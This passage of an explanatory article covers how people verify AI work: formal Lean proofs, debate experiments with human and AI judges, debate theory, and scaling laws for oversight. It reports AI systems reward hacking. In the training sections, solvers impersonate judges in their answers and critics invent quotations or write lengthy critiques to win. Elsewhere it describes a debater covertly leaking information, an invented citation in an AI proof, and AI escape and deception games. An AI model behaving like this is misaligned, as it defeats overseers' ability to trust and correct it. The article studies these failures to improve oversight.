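Other theorems depend on definitions that are harder to state precisely. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, along with about 230,000 lines of Lean. The proof was far shorter than the one for the Riemann hypothesis, but Liu notes that mathematicians disputed whether its formal statement matched the informal one. Of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote about them a few days later, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the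 original problems.

Formal proof can also help an author whose argument is wrong. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* describes a reviewer who advised an author to formalise an argument in Lean before submitting it anywhere, using AI agents for most of the typing. After months of work, the author learned exactly where the argument failed, without a referee having to search for the gap.

### Eleven mistakes in 50 statements

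*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measure of how often experts get a formal statement wrong. The group took unusual care, spending ten months writing Lean statements, without proofs, of the main theorems of 50 papers from the Annals, one of the field's top journals. People with experience of both Lean and research mathematics then reviewed every statement for wrong edge cases, missing assumptions and departures from the paper.

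After that review, the group had two AI models audit each statement, one of them twice:

| Result of the AI audits | Statements |
|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 |
| Mistake in the formal statement | 11 |
| Assumption missing from the original paper | 7 |

After careful human review, 22% of the statements still contained a mistake. With only 50 statements, the 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 35%. The group checked the AI's findings by hand and corrected the statements before release. Nobody has reported another mistake since, which is encouraging but does not show that none remain.

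The rate for research mathematics as a whole could be higher. The group rated 207 papers from 1 to 5 by how hard their theorems would be to state in Lean. Of the 50 it chose, 47 were rated 1 or 2 and none were rated 4 or 5. In several fields, Lean's library still lacks the basic definitions needed to state a modern theorem. A larger collection of 3,604 formal statements, mostly of open problems, has had 511 corrections, or about one for every seven statements, although some statements may have needed more than one.

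The seven gaps in the original papers were mostly trivial, but each made the theorem false as written. One paper gives an upper bound that includes the logarithm of a number, but does not say that the number must be at least 2. If that number is 1, its logarithm is 0 and so is the bound, but the bounded quantity is positive. The journal's referees may have read past such gaps because they knew what the author meant. Formalisation exposes them because a computer works only from the written text.

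Proving a statement catches some of the remaining mistakes. By October, outside teams had submitted accepted formal proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. Unless Lean itself is unsound, a proved statement is true, which rules out mistakes like the missing "at least 2". But it could still be weaker than the theorem in the paper. This kind of mistake is more dangerous for anyone relying on an AI's proof, because a weaker statement is often easier to prove.

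### Is checking the same as understanding?

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected to trusting a proof because a machine had checked it. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in their own work, and errors tend to surface along the way. In their view, a machine's verification of a computer program is too long and dull for anyone to do this with it, so people never come to trust it as they would a good proof.

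*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) applies the argument to AI proofs in Lean. It accepts that such proofs give grounds for belief, but argues that they become mathematics only when people extract the ideas, criticise them and build them into their own understanding. First Proof offers some support for this view. A June referee found that one of the flawless solutions was the known human proof with its "conceptual underpinnings stripped out". A reader could confirm every line and still learn little about why the theorem is true.

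*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* replies that, for problems people can state formally, a formal check can settle correctness first, instead of peer review. Mathematicians can then study the proof without worrying that it is wrong, and decide what is interesting in it.

For oversight, the reply is stronger. Someone who wants to rely on a theorem needs to know that it is true, and 17 million lines checked by several programs are better evidence of that than a tired referee's opinion. A proof that nobody can learn from would be a real loss to mathematics, but that would not make it wrong. Mathematicians also seem able to understand such proofs later. Within a week of the Riemann proof, they were checking a shorter version of it. Earlier, in May, nine mathematicians explained an OpenAI argument about distances between points in the plane. Others used the method behind one of the company's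 August results to construct new examples.

The objection still has some force in one respect. To judge whether a formal statement matches the intended claim, an expert has to understand its definitions and the problem behind it. If AI systems begin to state theorems about concepts they have also invented, no one may know what the statements were supposed to mean, and experts would have to understand the concepts before they could judge whether the results are correct.

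### What other fields lack

Mathematics has an unusual advantage because a proof's validity depends only on the proof and the results it uses. Any competent person can examine a disputed step, and a counterexample settles the argument. The three psychiatrists had no such way to settle their dispute. Because the rules of inference are exact, a machine can easily apply them to millions of lines and get the same result each time.

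A scientific conclusion can be wrong even when the reasoning behind it is valid. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a result in physics depends on modelling assumptions and on approximations that hold only under certain conditions, and that biology depends even more on whether a theory fits the evidence. Computer programs are closer to mathematics, since a formal proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification can be wrong, just as a formal statement of a theorem can.

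Medicine is harder to check by formal proof than mathematics is. A computer could in principle prove that a treatment follows from a set of guidelines and a patient's record. The proof would not help if the record listed the wrong drug or the guidelines did not suit that patient, so someone would still have to examine the patient.

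## Human judges who hear AI systems argue

No computer can check most diagnoses, reviews or forecasts the way Lean checks a proof, but one AI system can look for flaws in another's answer and point them out to a person. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a structured version of this called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. If refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, the judge can pick the right answer without having to find it alone.

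### One question, step by step

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 100 questions about science and technology. One question concerned US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true answer was that the country banned such flights, which held back an existing market. The false answer was that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. A debate had four steps:

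1. The judge said whether they believed that people had ever built reliable supersonic aircraft.
2. The judge chose one of the two answers and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one answer each, in three rounds of up to 100 words per copy. In the first round, one cited a 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over the US and the Concorde airliner, which entered service in 1976. The other argued that nobody can ban a kind of flight that does not yet work.
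4. The judge chose an answer again and gave a new confidence rating.

In consultancy, the usual comparison, a single copy of the model argued for one answer, which was false half the time. The judge could question the model between rounds. This setup represents the ordinary case where a person hears only from the AI that gave the answer.

The question is flawed because Concorde entered service three years after the ban, so there was hardly an existing market to hold back. Carro and colleagues based the true answers on reliable sources, but no specialist verified them.

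The judges were members of the public without expertise in these subjects. They stood in for experts facing a system that knows more than they do. An aviation historian would already know the answer and would learn nothing from the debate. Researchers could instead give experts questions that no expert can answer, but then there would be no known correct answers to score the judges against.

### What the human judges gained

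Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human judgments. The table gives the share of right answers before and after the judges heard the arguments.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, followed by a different but related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
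| Debate, majority vote of three judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In the main debate group of 92 people, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 switched the other way, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group of 80, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. Consultancy still raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73, more than debate did.

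The debate group began below the 50% expected from coin tosses, which left it more room to improve, but this low start explains only roughly a quarter of its gain. If its 23 switchers had changed their answers without regard to the truth, accuracy would have risen only to about 46%. Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. The two groups finished nine percentage points apart, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate.

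Two other groups also read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups, which had 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so the gain from debate is probably closer to 10 points than to 16. After reading the debate, these judges still chose the wrong answer about 40% of the time.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but their results do not establish this. After the debate about US policy, for instance, a judge might have to say whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on such questions was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original ones. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 1.0, so the result is no evidence that these judges did better than guessing. The argument for transfer is that this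 group finished with nearly the same accuracy as the main debate group, but the confidence interval for the difference spans 28 points.

Carro and colleagues obtained their voting results by sorting existing judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The judges never voted together. Weighted voting counts each vote in proportion to the judge's confidence. If two judges choose the false answer with confidence ratings of 40 and 30, and the third chooses the true one with 90, the true answer wins 90 to 70. Weighted voting was right for 47 groups and a simple majority for 45, too small a difference to show that the weights helped. Three judges who are each right 58.6% of the time and err independently would reach about 63% by majority vote, so most of the improvement over a single judge is what we would expect from voting alone.

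After judges talked in small groups for three to ten minutes, their accuracy had not improved (63.0% before, 62.2% after), but their average confidence had risen from 66 to 71.

### Mixed results for AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI models, most of which could already answer many of the questions correctly. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. Accuracy for Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

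The researchers also told model judges to hold a true or false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft do not exist, so that some would start out wrong. Debate then helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o but not the other three large models. The judges who started out wrong had probably learned the facts in training and were wrong because of an instruction, so they are a poor substitute for a person who lacks the information.

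*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. One AI gave an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic recognised wrong answers better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds mathematics problems and concludes that the judge must be above a certain level of capability to benefit.

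### Why hiding a text favours debate

Early experiments with human judges used a different kind of knowledge gap. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters could read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words but the judge could not, so the judge stood in for a non-expert and someone who had read the story stood in for an expert.

Short debates failed to help judges in 2022, but in 2023 Michael and colleagues found that longer ones worked better than consultancy. The best-known result comes from Khan and colleagues in 2024. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that non-expert human judges in that study reached up to 88% accuracy. Another 2024 study, which used AI judges, found little consistent benefit when the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judges.

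Suppose a judge who cannot read a story must decide whether a character lied. A consultant arguing that she did can quote the one line that looks suspicious, and the judge cannot find the line that clears her. In a debate, the opposing debater can quote that line. Debate then helps by supplying missing evidence, which is easier than helping a judge assess evidence they already have. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage.

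The judges in these experiments also knew that the quotations were real, because software had verified them. The referees of the First Proof problems had no such guarantee, and one AI proof attributed an invented theorem to a real paper. The hidden-story result is most relevant to someone overseeing work too long to read, such as a large body of code, if something can verify the quotations. It is less relevant to a physician who has the whole case file and must decide what it means.

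### Judges with strong opinions

Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. The debaters and consultants were all copies of GPT-4o and could cite sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions.

People with mainstream views were 71% accurate after debate and 56% accurate after consultancy. For sceptics, the figures were 69% and 64%. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2), although a figure caption in the paper describes it as significant. Debate may therefore protect some people from a misleading adviser more than others, and the paper does not show that it persuades sceptics in particular.

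The consultancy results depend heavily on how often the consultant is wrong. The study's counts imply that judges finished with the right answer in 84% of sessions with a truthful consultant and 37% of those with a consultant arguing for a falsehood. Rahman and colleagues assigned the false side in about half of the sessions, but a real system usually gives its own best answer. If that answer is right in a share q of cases, the judges' expected accuracy is

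0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

Judges' accuracy after consultancy would exceed the 70% they achieved with debate once the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, judges would reach about 79% after consultancy, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer. The calculation assumes that an AI that is honestly mistaken is as persuasive as one that has to argue for a falsehood. Even so, a consultant that is wrong half the time is an easy baseline for debate to beat.

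### Judges who already know the AI's answer

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used a harder comparison. Participants dealt with an AI that gave its own answer, and they knew it was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions, which covered law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language.

In the first experiment, each of 192 people answered four questions alone, then questioned the AI in a chat and answered again. Half first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. Across all participants, accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still significantly below the AI's 75%.

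Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) in which the AI's original answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy implies that they gave the wrong answer in about 18% of the cases in which the AI was originally right, and these errors outnumbered their corrections. The 37.5% figure also slightly overstates their ability to correct the AI, because in 20 of the 72 cases the AI supported the right answer during the chat. In another 40, participants caught the AI contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways.

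Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without, but it made people more accurate on the questions that the AI got wrong. This was the only benefit that Recchia and colleagues found from either kind of help they tested. It matters for oversight because a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's errors. However, the finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

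People had far more time in the second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. All of them saw the AI's answer and reasoning before starting their research. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. For a question about translating "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, the list began with the meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the options.

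The lists did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. Specialists thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better lists might work.

Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who confirms three minor claims in the AI's argument may feel surer of its conclusion, even if the mistake is in a fourth. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment had no randomly assigned group that did the research without seeing the AI's answer. Misleading web pages could also have made people more confident in a wrong answer.

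A separate group of ten people never saw the AI's answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show whether seeing the answer first lowers scores, but the result is a good reason to run a randomised test.

### Training AI systems through debate

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to train an AI. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The model may learn to win high scores without doing the task well, which is called reward hacking. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with an AI judge and no opponent. In one case, the judge's approval rate rose from 57% to 91% while the model's accuracy fell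 from 33% to 25%. Even the strongest of the main judges accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were trained to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate also keeps the answers from getting worse. One model learned to play both solver and critic on mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

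Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its scores kept rising. It learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not collapse. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed 45% of the gap between that and training without one. Avoiding the collapse matters more than the extra two points, because in a field without ground truth nobody would know when to stop training.

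But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it won nearly every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues think this is the default outcome, and they prevented it by limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer. The limit also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. When the researchers weakened the judge further, critics invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made that judge more reliable. Even critics told to confirm correct solutions learned to nitpick, because they scored only when the judge rejected the solution.

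### Would experts gain as much?

Debate probably works better with experts than with members of the public. Experts can check a critic's claims, as the AI judges that benefited in Elasky and colleagues' experiments did. A critic could also direct an expert's limited time to the weakest step of a long argument. The skin specialists who gave up right answers because of irrelevant citations might have kept them if a second AI had pointed out what the citations left out.

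Carro and colleagues cite evidence from the hidden-story experiments that judges may also do better when the debaters are stronger models. But judges became less accurate as the consultant improved, according to Recchia and colleagues. An opponent of equal ability seems to offset some of the danger of a persuasive AI.

Experts start with more right answers that a debate could lead them to abandon. Among the 324 people who read a debate in Carro and colleagues' study, 35% of those who began with the wrong answer corrected it, and 16% of those who began with the right one abandoned it. At those rates, debate would improve accuracy only for people who are right less than about 69% of the time on their own. Experts would probably abandon a smaller share of their right answers, but these experiments did not measure how much smaller.

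The debaters in the human experiments had also not trained against their judges. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to exploit a weakness in an AI judge until the researchers changed the rules. People have different weaknesses, but a system trained long enough on human verdicts might learn to exploit those too. A word limit that works for one judge may not work for another.

Comparisons with a realistic alternative are also scarce. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which a method like debate helped human judges more than hearing a modern AI defend its own answer. The human experiments by Carro and by Rahman did not make this comparison, because their consultants had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. For now, the option with the best support is to have a second AI write one short critique, instead of holding a full debate, and have the expert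 check its claims before deciding. That evidence comes from AI judges working on code and puzzles, so a hospital or journal would first have to test this method on its own reviewers, using cases with known answers.

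## How much human judgment debate needs in theory

The judges in those experiments read every argument, which is possible with a few hundred words but not with a million lines of code. In theory, a person could settle a dispute over that much code by checking one small point, if the two AI systems first narrow the dispute to that point.

### From eight numbers to one

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that the two AI systems take turns making short statements before a human judge. Suppose that one AI, the claimant, says that these eight numbers add up to 182, and the other, the critic, disagrees:

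14, 27, 9, 31, 22, 18, 40, 11

The correct sum is 172. In each round, the claimant must say what each half of the disputed list adds up to, and the critic chooses which half to dispute.

| Round | Disputed claim | The claimant's two halves | The critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight add up to 182 | First four: 81; last four: 101 | Last four |
| 2 | The last four add up to 101 | 22 and 18: 40; 40 and 11: 61 | Last two |
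| 3 | The last two add up to 61 | Seventh number: 40; eighth number: 21 | Eighth number |

The judge looks at the eighth number, sees 11 instead of 21, and rules for the critic without adding up the list. The claimant could not have avoided this, because if the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too. If the claimed halves don't add up to the claimed total, the critic can point that out and the judge only has to check one addition. An honest claimant is safe, because every path ends at a number that the judge can see is right. A list of a million numbers would take only 20 rounds.

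Irving and colleagues describe the gain in terms of computational complexity. A judge who reads a single argument can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and, most researchers believe, many other problems.

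"AI Safety via Debate" tested its theory only in a far simpler setting, where debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%, but because the judge was a program, the result provides little evidence about human judges.

### Counting the bits a judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure how much a judge must read. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem is the number of bits a judge must inspect to always reach the right verdict, if the honest debater plays perfectly. The bits can come from the transcript or the problem's data, and the judge can choose each one after seeing the previous ones.

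If the answer depends on all n bits of the data, then

debate query complexity > log₂ n

If a circuit with s gates can compute the answer, then

debate query complexity ≤ log₂ s + 3

A gate is one elementary logical step with two inputs. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1.

The upper bound comes from a technique called cross-examination. Suppose a circuit has a million gates and the claimant is lying about its final output. The claimant must write down the value of every gate. Since the final value is wrong, at least one gate's value does not follow from its inputs, and the critic names that gate. Naming one gate in a million takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The judge reads those 20 bits, then the gate's two inputs and its output, which makes 23 bits in total. If the critic names a gate that is correct, the claimant wins. Doubling the circuit's size adds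 only one bit, so a billion gates would require 33.

The lower bound comes from counting the bits a judge might read. Each bit has two possible values, so a judge who reads at most ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different bits across all possible inputs. The judge will miss a change in any bit outside that set. For a million bits that all matter, ℓ must be at least 20. A judge who chooses bits at random and can accept being wrong a third of the time would still need 17.

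Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of queries grows in proportion to log n, where n is the number of bits of data. The proportion depends on the problem. For a million bits, their bound is 43 queries if judging the original debate takes a circuit with n² gates, and 63 if it takes n³ gates. Both are tiny compared with a million, but the proof doesn't support their conclusion that a million bits require only around 20 queries regardless of how complex the problem is.

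### What the count leaves out

Every bit of human judgment counts equally, however hard it is to obtain. A person can check an AND gate in a second. Deciding whether a skin lesion is malignant also yields a single bit, but it may take a pathologist several minutes, and a second pathologist may disagree.

The judge also has to know the circuit, meaning an exact breakdown of the task into elementary steps. Nobody has one for a diagnosis or a peer review. A formal proof provides one, but a computer can check every step of it, so no critic is necessary.

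The debaters in this theory have unlimited computing power, so the critic always finds the faulty gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the bound holds for limited debaters, and whether debates between real language models come close to it. Kenton and colleagues, who trained models through debate on mathematics problems, note that verifying an answer can require deriving it independently. That is much harder than pointing to one bad step, so debate loses some of its theoretical advantage.

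### Human judgment as an oracle

Many disputes end in a question that only a person can answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a company's software. The dispute over the change narrows to one function, then to one line that uses a software library, and finally to which version of the library the company runs. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

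Theorists model the human as an oracle that takes a question and returns yes or no. The debaters can use its answers but cannot see how it reaches them. In the simplest version, the oracle is always right.

A noisy oracle sometimes gives a wrong answer at random, and asking again helps. If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority of nine answers is wrong only about 2% of the time. But the formal guarantees can require far more repetition. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, reproduce a protocol for noisy judgment from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). To settle one disputed step, the judge averages this many answers:

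192 × (150K)² × log 100

K measures how strongly errors in individual answers affect the final result. Even if K is 1, the formula gives more than 19 million answers. Theorists often choose the constants in such formulas to simplify a proof, so a real debate might need far fewer. Still, real people might have to make a great many judgments in a debate that needs only one in theory.

The model also assumes that repeated answers to the same question are independent, but people's answers are not. The fingerprint examiners, for example, were much more likely to make a mistake on a pair of prints they had already misjudged.

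### When people are consistently wrong

Asking people again doesn't help if they get the question wrong every time. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI safety research involves many tasks like this, where there are no clear criteria for success and human judgment is systematically flawed.

A post from the UK's AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a debate that can tolerate some of these errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The critic can overrule the human answers to any questions it chooses, up to that share, so the claimant wins only with an argument that holds up whichever answers the critic overrules.

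The share is hard to define because people may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters trained to win could steer every dispute into the remaining 1%. A debater could exploit the web-page specialists this way just by learning which losing designs they would pick based on folk wisdom. A commenter on the post also asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no ground truth. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could provide better answers for comparison, at least for some questions.

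Another possible defence is a jury whose members have different biases. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed in 2026 that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argued on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might limit the risk. This is plausible, because a false claim would have to fool most of the jury. But as with the web-page specialists, a majority vote does not help if most jurors share a bias.

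Carro and colleagues ran a first test with AI judges, in which discussion improved accuracy on diverse panels but reduced it on panels of similar judges. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven had no reliable benefit. The diverse panels combined different models with different invented personalities, so it is unclear which mattered. The debaters also argued for fixed statements, whereas a debater trained to exploit a jury would look for the claims most likely to fool it.

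Variety among AI judges is also hard to achieve. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), juries that mixed model families still did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. Many judges may err in the same direction. In about 60–65% of their errors, the three best AI judges in *SLMJury* (2026) accepted a wrong solution, a tendency a dishonest claimant could exploit.

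### Flaws that neither side can find

The critic in the sum example could easily tell which half was wrong. In an obfuscated argument, both sides may know there is a flaw, but neither can find it with reasonable effort.

The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrates obfuscated arguments with prime numbers. Suppose the claimant says that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. The claimant divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and says that none contains a factor. A fast test shows both AI systems that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and no known method lets an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time. The critic therefore has to guess which range contains a factor, and will probably guess wrong and lose. Obfuscated arguments also arose unplanned in earlier experiments with people.

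One solution is to make the claimant write out the complete argument, as in the 2023 protocol, but that gives up much of the efficiency of narrowing a dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead changed the critic's job from finding the flaw to estimating probabilities. In their prover-estimator protocol, the claimant is the prover and the critic is the estimator. Each round has three steps:

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
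2. The estimator gives probabilities for which subclaims are true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.

A person judges the final subclaim. The prover earns rewards along the way only by correctly identifying the direction of the estimator's errors.

In the prime-number example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the 1,000 ranges contains the smaller factor and that each range is equally likely to contain it. Each subclaim is then 99.9% likely to be true, but they cannot all be true, so the estimator can still reject the prover's conclusion. The prover does not know where the factor is either, so it cannot find a probability that is noticeably wrong, and it gets almost no reward.

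The protocol's guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- **Stability.** If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number.
- **Answerable subclaims.** An honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim it raises.
- **Few subclaims at a time.** With q subclaims per round, the estimator's effort includes a factor of 2^(3q). That is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten.

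The protocol needs the first two only to ensure that honest provers win. An estimator can defeat dishonest provers without them, but only on average over many questions. When an honest prover cannot find a stable argument, the protocol rejects a true claim, which is a safer mistake than accepting a false one.

The guaranteed reward for honesty can also be very small. With d levels of subclaims, it is 1/ρ^(d+1). If ρ is 4 and d is 10, the reward is about one four-millionth, which would probably be too small to notice in real training.

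An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found the error, fixed it by changing the definition, and became co-authors.

### Arguments that one mistake can overturn

Two of those three researchers led work on a simpler protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the claimant says 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the claimant is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a paper that doesn't support the claim, and ten picks would find at least one about 95% of the time.

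If the claimant instead says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single false one among those 50 would overturn the majority, and checking ten at random would have only a 20% chance of finding it. The protocol therefore lets the critic object that the argument is too sensitive to individual errors, in which case the claimant loses.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with the same ρ as in the stability condition. ρ is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. When a claim is false, a critic who samples correctly has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim in each round. With d rounds, the number of repetitions grows roughly as ρ^d. Suppose each claim rests on 99 papers or other subclaims, ρ is 4 and there are three rounds. Then ρ^d is 64, whereas there are 970,299 final subclaims to check if every one must be checked.

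Honesty is each debater's best strategy in this protocol, whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question separately. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box. Any major improvement would have to use knowledge about how people judge, such as which kinds of questions they get wrong.

The protocol works poorly for arguments in which every step matters. A 50-step proof fails if any step is wrong, so ρ is 50 and sampling saves nothing. But if a diagnosis depends on only one test result, ρ is 1, because the critic knows which subclaim to dispute.

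Evidence can also be less independent than it looks. *automated alignment is harder than you think*, the post that accompanies the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, says debate still lacks a good way to combine correlated evidence. Suppose a conclusion needs only one of five studies to be right, and each has an 80% chance of being right. If the studies are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.03%. If they all use the same data and are either all right or all wrong, that chance is 20%. A judge who sees one study at a time cannot tell which case applies.

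### A correct verdict with a hidden purpose

A debater can also influence the judge without causing a wrong verdict. Suppose an AI correctly argues to a physician that a patient needs an implant, but takes all its examples from one manufacturer. The physician hears only true statements and reaches the right verdict, but comes away with a better opinion of that manufacturer.

Holland and colleagues study a mathematical version of this problem. Their debater must report a probability at each step, and the rules tolerate small inaccuracies. The debater can shift its reports slightly up or down to reveal information about something the judge never asked about. Each shift is too small to lose the debate, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

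A proposed check looks for reports that keep deviating in the same direction over several rounds. This limits the strategy but gives the judge more work. It would miss the bias in the implant example, which lies in the choice of examples and not in any number. The model also measures only what a transcript reveals, not whether a person's opinion changes as a result.

### How success falls as the gap in ability grows

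Theorems about perfect debaters do not show how often a weaker overseer would succeed in practice. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this from games between AI models. In each game, an overseer tries to stop an opponent that is trying to deceive it. As in chess, both have Elo ratings, and the difference between them predicts the result:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

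An overseer with the same rating as the opponent has a 50% chance of winning. That chance falls to 24% if the opponent is 200 points ahead, 9% at 400 points, and 1% at 800 points.

These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues compared them with general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI answers they prefer. In their model, skill at a game stays flat until an AI is capable enough to play it, then rises with general ability and eventually levels off. They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed with a 400-point gap in general ability:

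| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. As the gaps grow, the success rate in debate approaches 50%, while the rates in the other games fall further.

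The estimates assume the best number of intermediate steps. At each step, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of success, all three succeed only 51% of the time.

In one result that favours debate, more capable judges did better on a set of factual questions, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set of questions, the judges' ability made little difference.

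None of this closely resembles expert work. All the players were AI models, and the opponents were deceptive because they were instructed to be. An AI narrator decided whether the AI in the wargame had escaped, and the same fictional scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, was a target for manipulation in 12% of the stories. The hidden flaws in the code were often obvious to people.

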